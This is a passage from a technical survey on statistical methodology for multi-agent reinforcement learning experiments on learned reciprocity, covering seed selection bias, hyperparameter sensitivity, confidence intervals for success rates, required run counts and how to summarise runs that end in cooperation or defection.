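With few seeds, the researcher may also pick the wrong setting. Suppose one of the 20 settings succeeds 90% of the time and the other 19 succeed 30% of the time. With 3 seeds per setting, and ties broken at random, the researcher picks the good setting about 61% of the time. With 10 seeds, that rises to about 98%. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, based on 10,000 simulated experiments. Each experiment tuned on two of six environments and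 then tested on all six. The conclusions varied more between experiments when the researcher chose settings using 3 seeds than when using 100.

Oesterheld and colleagues' LOLA search covered 128 settings with 5 seeds each. If every setting had a true success rate of 10%, about one would succeed in at least three of its five runs by luck alone. Luck may explain why one of the settings they reran succeeded only once in 20 new runs.

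Zhao and colleagues showed only the best setting for each method in their one-step IPD, and they don't mention rerunning it with new seeds. They used 20 runs per setting, which limits the bias from picking the best one. If every setting had a true success rate of 50%, trying 20 settings would almost never produce a score of 20 out of 20. But if every setting had a true rate of 90%, at least one would score 20 out of 20 with 93% probability. Tabular LOLA could therefore fail occasionally despite its perfect score. Selection can't explain the gap between that score and LOLA's complete failure on the transformed table.

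### Reporting fresh seeds

The remedy is to choose hyperparameters with one group of seeds and evaluate them with another. Meulemans and colleagues describe their procedure for each method as follows.

1. Fix the settings of the game itself.
2. Sweep the learning settings, averaging each combination over 3 seeds.
3. Keep the best combination, train it again with 5 fresh seeds and report only those runs.

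The hyperparameter search in the IPD covered three learning rates and two values for each of three other settings. If it crossed all of these, it had 24 combinations and took 72 tuning runs per method.

The final estimate has to use only the fresh runs. In the example above, the winning setting succeeded in all 3 tuning runs and would succeed in 2.5 of five new runs, on average. Pooling the two sets gives 5.5 out of 8, or 69%, still well above the true 50%.

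The final runs also have to use different seeds from the tuning runs. If a script always numbers its seeds from 0, five final runs will repeat the three tuning runs exactly and add only two new ones. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by adding 100,000 to every tuning seed. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu note in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) that papers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for evaluation, so readers often can't check for overlap.

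*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this approach two-stage tuning and describes it as a reasonable place to start, much better than the common practices of single-stage tuning and tuning by hand. But fresh seeds guard against selecting lucky runs only if the researcher draws them once. Suppose the true success rate is 50%, and a researcher who is disappointed by five new runs changes something trivial and runs five more. Each set of five runs has a 19% chance of at least four successes, and the chance that at least one of five sets does this well is 65%.

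Meulemans and colleagues' procedure gives a rate for one setting that isn't inflated by selecting lucky runs, but five runs at that setting don't show how nearby settings would perform. Their tables list the values they tried and the values they chose, but not how the other combinations performed. In the IPD, they chose a learning rate of 0.0003 for every method, the lowest of the three they tried, so an even lower one might have worked better. This matters most for M-FOS, the earlier shaping method that defected in their test, because a baseline whose best learning rate is at the edge of the search may still be badly tuned.

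### How narrow is the region that works?

#### Changing one setting at a time

The least compute-intensive way to show sensitivity is to start from a good setting and vary one hyperparameter at a time. Eimer and colleagues did this for three common algorithms on a range of single-agent tasks, with 5 seeds per value. Almost every hyperparameter mattered. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. But performance changed fairly smoothly between neighbouring values, and they found almost no interactions between hyperparameters on the two simple control tasks where they checked.

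Varying hyperparameters one at a time can make a method look robust when it isn't, because hyperparameters interact in social dilemmas. For two Q-learners with separate tables, the highest exploration rate ε that still allows cooperation depends on the learning rate α. In the game from the earlier table with T = 5, R = 4, P = 1, S = −1 and γ = 0.8, the fitted formula predicts cooperation when α rises from 0.05 to 0.1 with ε held at 0.01, and also when ε rises from 0.01 to 0.07 with α held at 0.05. It predicts failure if both rise, because the limit on ε at α = 0.1 is 0.018.

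A hyperparameter sweep can also make a method look ineffective. In the simplified LOLA game, no learning rate δ produces reciprocity while the assumed opponent step η is below its threshold, so a researcher who keeps η there and varies only δ will see every run fail.

#### A grid of success rates

A grid shows how two hyperparameters interact, because each cell reports how many runs succeeded with one combination of their values. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) provides a good recent example. Its agents live on a ring of patches. Some are permanently cooperators, which give up some payoff to produce a shared resource, and the rest are permanently defectors, which only consume it. The agents learn where to move, not whether to cooperate, so the study has no bearing on reciprocity. But its outcome is also a yes/no event that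 depends on the seed, namely whether the agents form bands that travel around the ring together.

Zhang and Zhao tried 15 learning rates each for cooperators and defectors, from 0.00625 to 0.8. They ran 10 seeds for each pair of rates, or 20 where the defectors' rate was 0.05, for a total of 2,400 training runs. At least half the runs travelled in 69 of the 225 pairs, and in all 69 the cooperators learned at least twice as fast as the defectors. The ratio of the two rates therefore mattered, and a sweep of either rate alone would not have shown this.

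The edge of the region was sharp. With the defectors' rate at 0.05, the number of travelling runs went from 0 to 19 out of 20 as the cooperators' rate rose 60%, from 0.079 to 0.126. Researchers often space learning rates by a factor of about three, as Meulemans and colleagues did in the IPD, and a sweep that coarse could miss the transition.

The region also moved with training time. After 50 episodes, at most one run in ten travelled at any of the settings tested. With longer training, bands appeared at lower cooperator rates and vanished at some settings where they had formed earlier. Zhang and Zhao therefore present their grid as results after 200 episodes, not as the final outcome of learning. Some tuning tools save computing time by giving every setting a short trial and continuing only the promising ones. If the outcome of interest appears late, those tools will discard the settings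 that lead to it.

When a grid has few seeds per cell, comparing neighbouring cells helps separate good settings from lucky runs, because a setting that really works usually has neighbours that also succeed. In the example with 20 equally good settings and 3 seeds, two or three cells would show 3 out of 3 and as many would show 0 out of 3, scattered at random. A researcher could easily misread that as a method that works only in a few narrow ranges of settings.

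#### A single number

Grids become unmanageable beyond two or three hyperparameters. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce sensitivity to one number, the difference between two scores:

Φ = (average over games of the best score in each game) − (best average score that one setting achieves over all games)

The left-hand score allows retuning for each game, while the right-hand score uses one setting for all of them. Adkins and colleagues first rescale the scores because rewards differ in scale between games, but success rates already run from 0 to 1, so they don't need this step. Here is an invented example with three games.

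| Assumed step η | Game A | Game B | Game C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 60% | 100% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 10% | 47% |
| **Best for each game** | 90% | 90% | 100% | 93% |

The sensitivity is 93 − 70 = 23 percentage points. Suppose a rival method's best score is 80% in each of the three games, and the same setting achieves it in all of them. Its sensitivity is zero. The first method scores 13 points higher than the rival if the researcher may retune for each game, and 10 points lower if not. Adkins and colleagues suggest plotting the retuned score against the sensitivity. In over 4.3 million runs, they tested variants of PPO that rescale its inputs or learning signals. The variants that raised the retuned score also raised the sensitivity, although practitioners often expect this rescaling to make tuning easier.

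Retuning can go unnoticed in a social-dilemma experiment. When Meulemans and colleagues got LOLA to work by adding the naive gradient, they changed the mixture with the number of imagined steps. LOLA's own gradient had a weight of 1 for one or two steps, 0.75 for three, 0.6 for ten and 0.4 for 20. Their explanation of why the added gradient helps may well be right, but the curves don't show how well a single mixture would have done across all numbers of steps.

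Φ has two weaknesses. It measures whether a good setting carries over to other games, so a method that works only at η = 1, and fails at 0.9 and 1.1, has a Φ of zero if η = 1 works in every game. Luck also inflates Φ, because each game's best score comes from fewer runs than the shared score. With 20 equally good settings, a true rate of 50%, five games and 3 seeds, a method with no sensitivity would have a Φ of about 0.24. With the 200 runs per setting that Adkins and colleagues used, it would be about 0.04.

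### Giving the baseline the same chance

A new method nearly always has more hyperparameters than the method it improves on. Zhao and colleagues list this among the limitations of POLA, which adds two penalty strengths and the number of outer steps to LOLA's hyperparameters. Because a researcher can tune such a method further, some of its advantage may come from the extra search.

Part of the advantage of trying more hyperparameter settings is luck. If two methods both succeed half the time at every setting, and a researcher tries 5 settings of one and 25 of the other with 3 seeds each, the chance that at least one setting succeeds on all 3 seeds is 49% for the first method and 96% for the second. Retesting the chosen settings on new seeds removes this advantage, but not the advantage of searching more when settings really differ. If each setting's true success rate were drawn uniformly between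 0 and 100%, the best of 5 settings would average 83% and the best of 25 would average 96%, and retesting them on new seeds would give the same averages.

Eimer and colleagues therefore ask for the same tuning budget for every method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends that if an algorithm with one hyperparameter gets n values, an algorithm with two should get n combinations in total. This instead favors the algorithm with fewer hyperparameters, since nine trials can cover nine values of one hyperparameter but only three values each of two. A researcher who thinks this is unfair can report results at several budgets.

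The number of hyperparameters is a poor guide to how much tuning a method needs. Adkins and colleagues propose counting only those that a researcher must tune to get close to peak performance. POLA's results in the full-history IPD hardly changed when its outer penalty went from 30 to 200, so it would not count in that range.

Zhao and colleagues seem to have compared POLA with LOLA fairly. In the one-step IPD, they tuned mainly two hyperparameters for each method. In the full-history IPD and the Coin Game, they tried eight values of LOLA's assumed opponent step in each game, along with a few other learning rates, and they say they did not tune POLA extensively in the full-history IPD. POLA does use more computation, since each of its outer steps takes three batches of games and LOLA's takes two. Plotting progress against games played would therefore make POLA's curves 50% longer, which they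 say would not change their conclusions.

Their search method in the one-step IPD is weaker. They raised or lowered each hyperparameter until the results stopped improving, which works if the success rate rises gradually towards the best setting. If LOLA scores 0% at the starting point and at every neighbouring value, the search has no direction to follow and stops, even if some distant setting works. The search is therefore least informative about the baselines that fail. A continuous measure such as the average reward would help by showing improvements that the success rate misses.

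Few papers run a fair search because it takes so much computing time. At about a day per Coin Game run, 20 settings with 3 seeds would have taken Zhao and colleagues 60 days for each method on one graphics processor. Automated search can help. With a budget of 10 full training runs, the tools Eimer and colleagues tested matched or beat the best single runs from sweeps that used 125. But results vary when the same search is repeated. In one of their tasks, five repetitions of random search over three hyperparameters gave an average cost (lower is better) of 401 with a standard deviation of 363, while another tool gave 119 with a standard deviation of 12. Ten runs also provide less information when each one only succeeds or fails.

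### "Can learn" and "usually learns"

Whether heavy tuning is a problem depends on the claim. If a paper claims only that self-interested agents can learn reciprocity from a given update rule, one setting that works is enough, however many the researcher tried. This result is legitimate and often interesting, since for years nobody knew whether learners of this kind could reciprocate. The researcher still has to show that the agents retaliate as well as cooperate, and that naive learners fail after a search of the same size. Otherwise, a few of the many runs may have passed because they started close to tit-for-tat.

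The opposite claim, that a baseline can't learn reciprocity, is much harder to support. One success refutes it, and failures are evidence only about the settings tried. A claim that LOLA fails in a particular game should always include the range of settings searched.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The rule can produce reciprocity | One setting that passes the behavioural tests, and naive learners that fail after an equal search |
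| It usually does so at this setting | A success rate from fresh seeds, with its confidence interval |
| It usually does so without careful tuning | Success rates over a grid, or for one shared setting across several games |
| It does so more reliably than another rule | Fresh-seed rates for both, after equal tuning budgets |

Papers often present evidence for one claim and state a different one in their conclusions. Zhao and colleagues claim that POLA learns reciprocity "more reliably than LOLA". Their experiments support this for tuned versions of both methods, across several reward factors and ways of storing a policy. That is more than most papers test, but the results don't show how POLA will behave in a new game with settings copied from the paper.

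A claim about how an untuned algorithm usually performs must also state the range of settings it covers. Adkins and colleagues mention an approach that samples hyperparameters at random and reports how likely the algorithm is to do well, though they object that practitioners don't tune this way. The result also depends on the range sampled. In Hutter's repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome for an assumed step between about 1 and 10. If a researcher samples steps evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100, a third of them fall in that band. If the range starts at 0.001 instead, only a fifth do. Researchers who plan to report such a figure should therefore fix and justify the range before running any experiments.

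## How many training runs a cooperation claim needs

Testing on fresh seeds keeps selection from inflating a success rate, but a few runs still give an imprecise estimate. A method that succeeds in 4 of 5 fresh runs could have a true success rate of 30% or 99%. Many published results on learned reciprocity come from 10 runs or fewer.

### How many runs published studies used

The table below includes two studies not used as sources so far. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shaping method in which an agent favours actions that benefit its partner when their past interaction has gone well for the agent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHAPER, the exploiting method that Lee and colleagues later re-implemented. The rows up to 2022 are included as history, since later work has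 overtaken their methods.

| Study | Year | Game | Runs per condition | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 2017 | IPD | 50 | Average reward, standard deviation |
| | | Coin Game | 10 | Average curve, standard error |
| Hutter | 2021 | Transparent prisoner's dilemma | 100 | Outcome frequencies, average payoffs |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2022 | IPD, one round of memory | 20 | Percentage of runs that find TFT |
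| | | IPD, full history | 10 | Average curve, 95% interval |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | 2022 | Prisoner's dilemma with similarity signal | 5, then 20 for six settings | Number of successful runs |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | 2024 | Coin Game, 3×3 | 10 | Average rewards |
| | | Coin Game, larger grids | 3 | Every run, against thresholds |
| Duque and colleagues | 2024 | IPD | 10 | Average, one standard deviation |
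| | | Coin Game, Negotiation Game | 10 | Average rewards |
| | | Commons Harvest Open | 10 | Score of the best run |
| Khan and colleagues | 2024 | IPD, matching pennies | 5 | Training curves |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 2024 | IPD, exact gradients | 64 or 32 | Averages over seeds |
| | | IPD, recurrent networks | 5 | Averages over seeds |
| Bertrand and colleagues | 2025 | IPD, Q-tables | 100 | How often cooperation emerges |
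| Lee and colleagues | 2026 | IPD, Coin Game | 5 or 3 | Averages |
| Weng and Lee | 2026 | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid of 900 agents | 30 | Average cooperation |

The number of runs depends more on how much computation the game requires than on the year of publication. Studies with small tables or exact gradients use 20 to 100 runs, and those with recurrent networks mostly use 3 to 10. Badjatiya and colleagues, who proposed the status-quo loss, say they fix no seeds. Runs with unrecorded seeds can still be independent, but nobody can repeat a particular run to find out why it failed.

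#### Counting trained agents, not tests

A large number of seeds in a caption may count tests rather than training runs. Khan and colleagues average SHAPER's Coin Game results over 100 seeds, but those seeds belong to the tests. They trained the SHAPER agents, fixed their parameters and then tested them against naive learners with new starting policies. Their matrix-game results use 20 such opponents. These tests show whether a trained SHAPER agent can shape a new opponent, but not how often training produces such an agent.

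The difference matters for the error bars. Suppose a researcher trains m agents and tests each one k times. If the agents' true scores have variance A and one agent's scores across tests have variance B, the variance of the overall average is

A/m + B/(mk).

With A = 1, B = 0.25, m = 5 and k = 100, this is 0.2005. Testing each agent 1,000 times instead of 100 lowers it only to 0.2001, while training ten agents instead of five halves it.

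Leagues, in which trained agents play each other, raise the same problem. Duque and colleagues played 10 trained agents of each kind against 10 of every other kind in the Coin Game, and Aghajohari and colleagues also used 10 agents per method. Playing 10 agents against 10 gives 100 pairings but only 10 training runs per method. When a method plays itself, each agent takes part in 19 of the 100 pairings, so one bad agent affects all 19 and the pairings can't count as 100 independent results.

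Duque and colleagues also tested their method in Commons Harvest Open, where seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. They followed the rules of an earlier contest, choosing the best agent from 10 seeds and evaluating it 100 times. This measures the best result that 10 runs can produce. If each run had a 10% chance of success, at least one of the 10 would succeed 65% of the time. With a 30% chance per run, that rises to 97%.

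They do mention typical behaviour in an appendix, where they vary the weight of the shaping term. At a low weight, "most runs" converged to a policy of eating apples as fast as possible. "Most" of 10 runs could mean 6 or 9, which would support quite different conclusions about the true rate.

#### Error bars that mean different things

In one paper, Foerster and colleagues used error bars of one standard deviation for the IPD, one standard error for the Coin Game and a 95% interval for a tournament between algorithms. For 10 runs with a standard deviation of 1, the bars would extend 1.00, 0.32 and 0.72 on either side of the average. Duque and colleagues' IPD figure uses one standard deviation and Zhao and colleagues' figure uses 95% intervals, so a reader has to convert one of them before comparing the two.

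### The exact interval for a success rate

If each run succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of successes in n runs follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k successes is

C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every p that the result does not rule out. At the lower end, the chance of k or more successes is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%.

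Suppose 1 run in 3 succeeds.

- The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³, which equals 0.025 at p = 0.008.
- The chance of at most one success is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)², which equals 0.025 at p = 0.906.

One success in three runs is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%. The common shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −20% to 87%. For three successes in three runs, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, as if three runs were enough to establish the rate exactly.

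| Runs | 60% of runs succeed | 80% of runs succeed | All succeed: true rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15–95% | 28–99% | 55% |
| 10 | 26–88% | 44–97% | 74% |
| 20 | 36–81% | 56–94% | 86% |
| 50 | 45–74% | 66–90% | 94% |
| 100 | 50–70% | 71–87% | 97% |

The width of the interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

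Given these intervals, some results that seem contradictory are compatible. One of Oesterheld and colleagues' LOLA settings succeeded in at least three of five runs, then in only one of 20 in a second experiment. Three of five is compatible with true rates from 15% to 95%, and one of 20 with rates from 0.1% to 25%. A true rate of 20% fits both results, so chance alone could explain the difference. By contrast, the intervals are far apart for their pretrained agents, which cooperated in 26 of 28 runs (76% to 99%), and their agents without pretraining, which cooperated in none of 26 (0% to 13%).

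The calculation assumes that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance and didn't use these results to choose the setting. It also covers only the variation that the seeds produce. Ten runs started from one saved network measure how often that network learns to reciprocate, but provide little evidence about other starting points.

### When every run succeeds, or none does

If all n runs succeed, the only question is how low the true rate could be, so a one-sided bound is enough. The chance of n straight successes is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

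p = 0.05^(1/n),

which is the last column of the table above. Three straight successes show only that the true rate is at least 37%. To claim a rate of at least 90%, a researcher needs 29 successes in a row, and for 95% the number is 59.

In Zhao and colleagues' one-step iterated prisoner's dilemma, tabular LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs. Even ignoring the bias from picking the best setting, that result supports a true success rate of at least 86%, so the method could still fail in one run out of seven.

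The same formula applies to baselines that fail in every run. Their naive learners found TFT in none of 20 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. If naive learners reached cooperation once in 50 runs, which would match the average reward of Foerster and colleagues' naive learners, a set of 20 runs would include no success about two-thirds of the time. On this evidence, a paper can reasonably say that independent learners "rarely" reciprocate, but not that they never do.

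### Telling two methods apart

A comparison takes more runs than a single estimate, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose that one method truly succeeds 60% of the time and another 90%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power) with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, the standard formula for the runs needed per method is

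n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

1. The average rate is 0.75, so the first term is 1.96 × √0.375 = 1.20.
2. The second term is 0.84 × √(0.24 + 0.09) = 0.48.
3. Their sum squared is 2.83, and dividing by 0.3² gives 31.5.

The researcher therefore needs about 30 runs per method. The formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation but needs somewhat more runs.

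| True success rates | Runs per method, standard formula | Runs per method, exact test (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 | 13 |
| 60% and 90% | 32 | 38 |
| 50% and 80% | 39 | 45 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 91 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 | 219 |

With only 5 or 10 runs per method, an exact test will usually find no significant difference between a method that produces cooperation in 60% of runs and one that does so in 90%. It would detect the difference about 5% of the time with 5 runs per method and about 15% with 10.

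With three runs per method, the test can't reach the 5% significance threshold. Suppose one method succeeds in all three runs and the other in none. If the methods were equally good, the three successes could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways, and in two of those, one method gets all three. A result this extreme therefore has a 10% chance of arising by luck. Passing the 5% threshold takes at least four runs per method, and with four, one method must succeed in every run and the other in none.

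#### Why the usual numbers of seeds are too small here

Reinforcement-learning researchers often use 3 to 10 seeds in other settings too, and the tuning simulations described earlier suggest this is risky even there. But a few seeds can be enough when scores cluster around a typical value and the methods differ greatly. If two methods' average scores are two standard deviations apart, about six runs of each are usually enough to detect the difference.

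Reciprocity experiments rarely show such a clear separation, because a run tends to end in either cooperation or defection. If each run is scored 0 or 1, success rates of 60% and 90% differ by 0.3, but individual runs have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the gap is only about 0.74 standard deviations. A researcher who chooses the number of seeds using a rule of thumb from a benchmark with clustered scores will therefore run too few.

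The right number of runs depends on the claim, so it is better to calculate it from the smallest difference that would matter. Weng and Lee's 30 seeds are about right for comparing success rates of 60% and 90%, but would be far too few for comparing 80% and 90%.

### What a run costs

The papers give the following times for one run. The last column is the time 30 runs would take one after another on the same machine.

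| Game | Study | One run | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD, one round of memory | Zhao and colleagues | Minutes, mostly, on free processors | A few hours |
| IPD, one round of memory | Aghajohari and colleagues | About 15 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| IPD, full history | Duque and colleagues | 50 minutes | 25 hours |
| IPD, full history | Zhao and colleagues | 8–10 hours | 10–12.5 days |
| Coin Game | Duque and colleagues | 30 minutes | 15 hours |
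| Coin Game | Zhao and colleagues | About 24 hours | 30 days |
| Negotiation Game | Duque and colleagues | 1 hour | 30 hours |
| Commons Harvest Open | Duque and colleagues | 24 hours | 30 days |

The studies used different hardware, so their training times aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues used older graphics processors, and when Aghajohari and colleagues trained POLA agents on a newer one, the Coin Game took 8 hours instead of 24. But the times in the table are short enough that computing time no longer justifies doing only ten runs in the IPD or the small Coin Game. With a method that trains in 30 minutes, one graphics processor could complete 30 runs each of the method and an equally fast baseline in 30 hours.

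Aghajohari and colleagues cut the batch to 512 games per update for their 3×3 Coin Game league so that they could run ten seeds faster. This may be why their paper gives a training time of 2 hours in one place and 15 minutes in another. Smaller batches give noisier updates, so the researchers used 2,048 games on larger grids to reduce the noise. A success rate measured with small batches may therefore not hold for large ones.

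Running the two methods different numbers of times can also save compute time. Suppose a run of the new method takes 8 hours and succeeds 90% of the time, and a run of the baseline takes 2 hours and succeeds 60% of the time. A simpler version of the formula above gives 29 runs of each, which would take 290 hours. Running the new method 15 times and the baseline 47 times gives about the same precision in 214 hours.

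A researcher can also plan to stop early if a method fails often in the first runs. If the true success rate is 90%, the chance of three or more failures in the first five runs is below 1%, so that result is good evidence against the claim. Five successes in a row are much weaker evidence for it, because they would happen 24% of the time even if the true rate were only 75%. The researcher has to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because stopping whenever the results look good will overestimate the rate.

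Reinforcement learning on a large language model can take much more computation, because the model has to generate text for every move. If one run takes two days on eight graphics processors, ten runs take 160 processor-days, and a comparison of two methods with 30 runs each takes 960. Few research groups could pay for that, so small samples will remain common in this area.

Seeds also introduce less variation when the agents are language models, because every run normally starts from the same pretrained model. The seed mostly changes which moves and texts the model samples during training. Three successes from one pretrained model are evidence about that model. To support a claim about language models in general, a researcher would do better to spread the runs over several models than to add seeds for one.

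### What a study with three runs can still claim

Even a study with three compute-intensive runs can show that a learning rule is able to produce reciprocity, given the controls described earlier, or refute a claim that it always does, because neither requires estimating a success rate.

Three runs per method can also contribute to a strong comparison if the researcher repeats it under several conditions. Aghajohari and colleagues trained LOQA, POLA and M-FOS three times each on each Coin Game grid size from 3×3 to 7×7. Above 3×3, no POLA or M-FOS run reached the paper's strong threshold, and only one LOQA run missed it, on the 7×7 grid. On that grid alone, LOQA's two successes in three runs against POLA's none are weak evidence. Across the four larger grids, LOQA succeeded in 11 of 12 runs and POLA in 0 of 12. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less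 than once in 10,000 times.

Luck therefore can't explain the difference, but the hyperparameters might. All three methods kept the settings that suited the small grid, except that LOQA got a larger batch. More seeds would not resolve this, because every POLA run would use the same possibly unsuitable settings. The pooled figure covers all four grids, and LOQA's success rate on the 7×7 grid alone could still be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

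Many runs in a simple game may not make up for having only a few in a game that needs more compute, because success in the simple game may not carry over. LOLA's success with tabular policies did not always extend to neural networks, even in the same game. Runs in the simple game are useful for finding bugs and ruling out settings that never work. For the game that needs more compute, the researcher should report the outcome of each of the three runs without claiming a rate.

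## Summarising runs that end in different outcomes

Listing every outcome takes up space when there are ten or more runs, and most papers report an average instead. An average works badly when each run ends in either cooperation or defection. Suppose a researcher trains ten pairs of agents on the IPD with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Six pairs end in mutual cooperation, where each agent earns 3 a round, and four end in mutual defection, where each earns 1. The average is 2.2 a round, which doesn't match the result of any run.

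1. The mean is (6 × 3 + 4 × 1)/10 = 2.2.
2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 6 × 0.8² + 4 × 1.2² = 9.6. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.03.
3. The standard error is 1.03/√10 = 0.33.
4. The multiplier for a 95% interval with ten runs is 2.262, so the interval is 2.2 ± 0.74, or about 1.5 to 2.9.

No run lies in the interval 2.2 ± 0.7. The interval is a fair estimate of the average over all the runs the researcher could have done, but a reader who sees it will probably imagine pairs that cooperate a little more than half the time. Ten pairs that did so would have the same mean, though the algorithm would be behaving differently. With eight successes, the same formula gives an interval of 2.0 to 3.2, which extends above 3, the highest average a pair can reach.

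Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a standard control task. The mean return was about −425, but most agents got about −450 and a few got about −250. Averaged learning curves are misleading too. If the payoffs of ten pairs each jump from 1 to 3 at different times, the average climbs smoothly, although no pair learned gradually.

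A small sample can also miss one of the outcomes. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, about 5% of DQN agents did very badly on another task, PuddleWorld, so ten runs would include no failures about 60% of the time. When the ten runs included no failures, four of the intervals computed from them missed the true mean. According to *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, three seeds would most likely show only DQN's successful runs on one of the paper's tasks. If a method produces reciprocity in 80% of runs, three runs will all show reciprocity about half the time.

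### The interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM), which many papers now use. The IQM is the average of the scores that remain after dropping the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. A quarter of ten runs is 2.5, so in the example 1.5 runs at 1 and 3.5 runs at 3 remain, and the IQM is (1.5 + 10.5)/5 = 2.4. Some papers round the quarter down. The formula in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, would drop two runs at each end and give 2.33.

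If a share s of the runs earns 3 and the rest earn 1, the interquartile mean (IQM) is 4s when s is between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range it is always 1, and above it is always 3.

| Successes in 10 runs | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

When eight of ten runs succeed, the IQM is 3.0 because it leaves out both failures, so the method ties with one that never fails. An interval from recomputing the IQM on random resamples of the ten runs helps a little. It spans 2.0 to 3.0, which shows that the runs differed but not how.

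Agarwal and colleagues designed the IQM for a different purpose, summarising scores across a suite of games. Their main example uses 26 Atari games, with scores rescaled so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1. A few games can dominate the mean (some agents score above 50 on one game), while the median doesn't change even if the agent scores zero on nearly half the games. Averaging the middle half of the scores, pooled across all games and runs, avoids both problems.

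In a suite like that, the extreme scores come largely from games that are nearly trivial or nearly impossible. A social-dilemma experiment usually has only one game, so the IQM drops runs that differ only in their seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* criticises dropping such runs. In its example, some DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately every time, and leaving them out would mean ignoring the algorithm's shortcomings. The paper adds that the IQM is most useful across collections of environments, which the metric's inventors confirmed was their intention.

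Later papers often repeat the recommendation without this condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the IQM as a way to reduce sensitivity to outlier seeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies it to nine seeds because results in several settings were heavy-tailed or had two peaks. Two peaks are a reason to avoid the IQM, since with nine seeds it could discard up to two failed runs. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) also recommends the IQM for multi-agent learning. Its argument is for games where all agents share one reward, so it doesn't cover social dilemmas.

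Agarwal and colleagues also propose the score distribution, which does suit this case. It plots the fraction of runs above each possible score. For the ten runs, the curve is at 100% below a score of 1, at 60% from 1 up to 3, and at zero from 3 upward. The flat stretch at 60% is the success rate, which is the same for any threshold between 1 and 3.

### Reporting each outcome

The simplest summary of the example is that six of ten runs succeeded, with an exact 95% interval of 26% to 88%. A plot with one dot or one thin learning curve per run lets readers check this summary. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) plots all five training runs separately for an experiment in which extra rewards encourage two learners to cooperate, and some of the runs reach only a minor degree of cooperation. It also plots each player's reward separately, which matters because a pair in which one agent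 always exploits the other has an average reward of 2.5 and could be mistaken for a half-cooperative run.

Real runs don't end at exactly 3 and 1, so it also helps to summarise each group separately, for example with a mean of 2.93 for the six cooperating pairs and 1.04 for the four defecting pairs. The average over successful runs should always appear with the number of successful runs, because it could be the same if only one run in ten had succeeded.

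It isn't always obvious that runs fall into two groups. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) presents twenty games that mix cooperation and competition. In one two-agent game, the returns of some algorithms seemed to form a low group at about 2,500 to 3,400 and a high group at about 42,000 to 117,000, with nothing in between. Returns for four algorithms, including a version of LOLA, fell by 59% to 93% between a baseline with seven seeds and an extension to ten. Adding three runs to seven can lower the average of positive scores by at most 30%, so the reported falls must compare the old seeds with the new ones or use a summary other than the average. Pant and Yu hypothesised that the first seven seeds had mostly landed in the high group.

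Pant and Yu checked three of the algorithms with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample is from the closest distribution with a single peak. With 16 runs each, the test rejected a single peak for two algorithms (p = 0.004 and 0.005) but not for the third (p = 0.35), which they describe as having one peak and high variance. Testing before claiming two groups is good practice, but failing to reject a single peak in 16 runs is weak evidence that there is only one. They also pooled runs trained under different reward schemes, and the pooling alone could produce two groups. In the IPD a researcher rarely needs such a test, because the trained policies show which outcome each run reached.

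### What counts as one result

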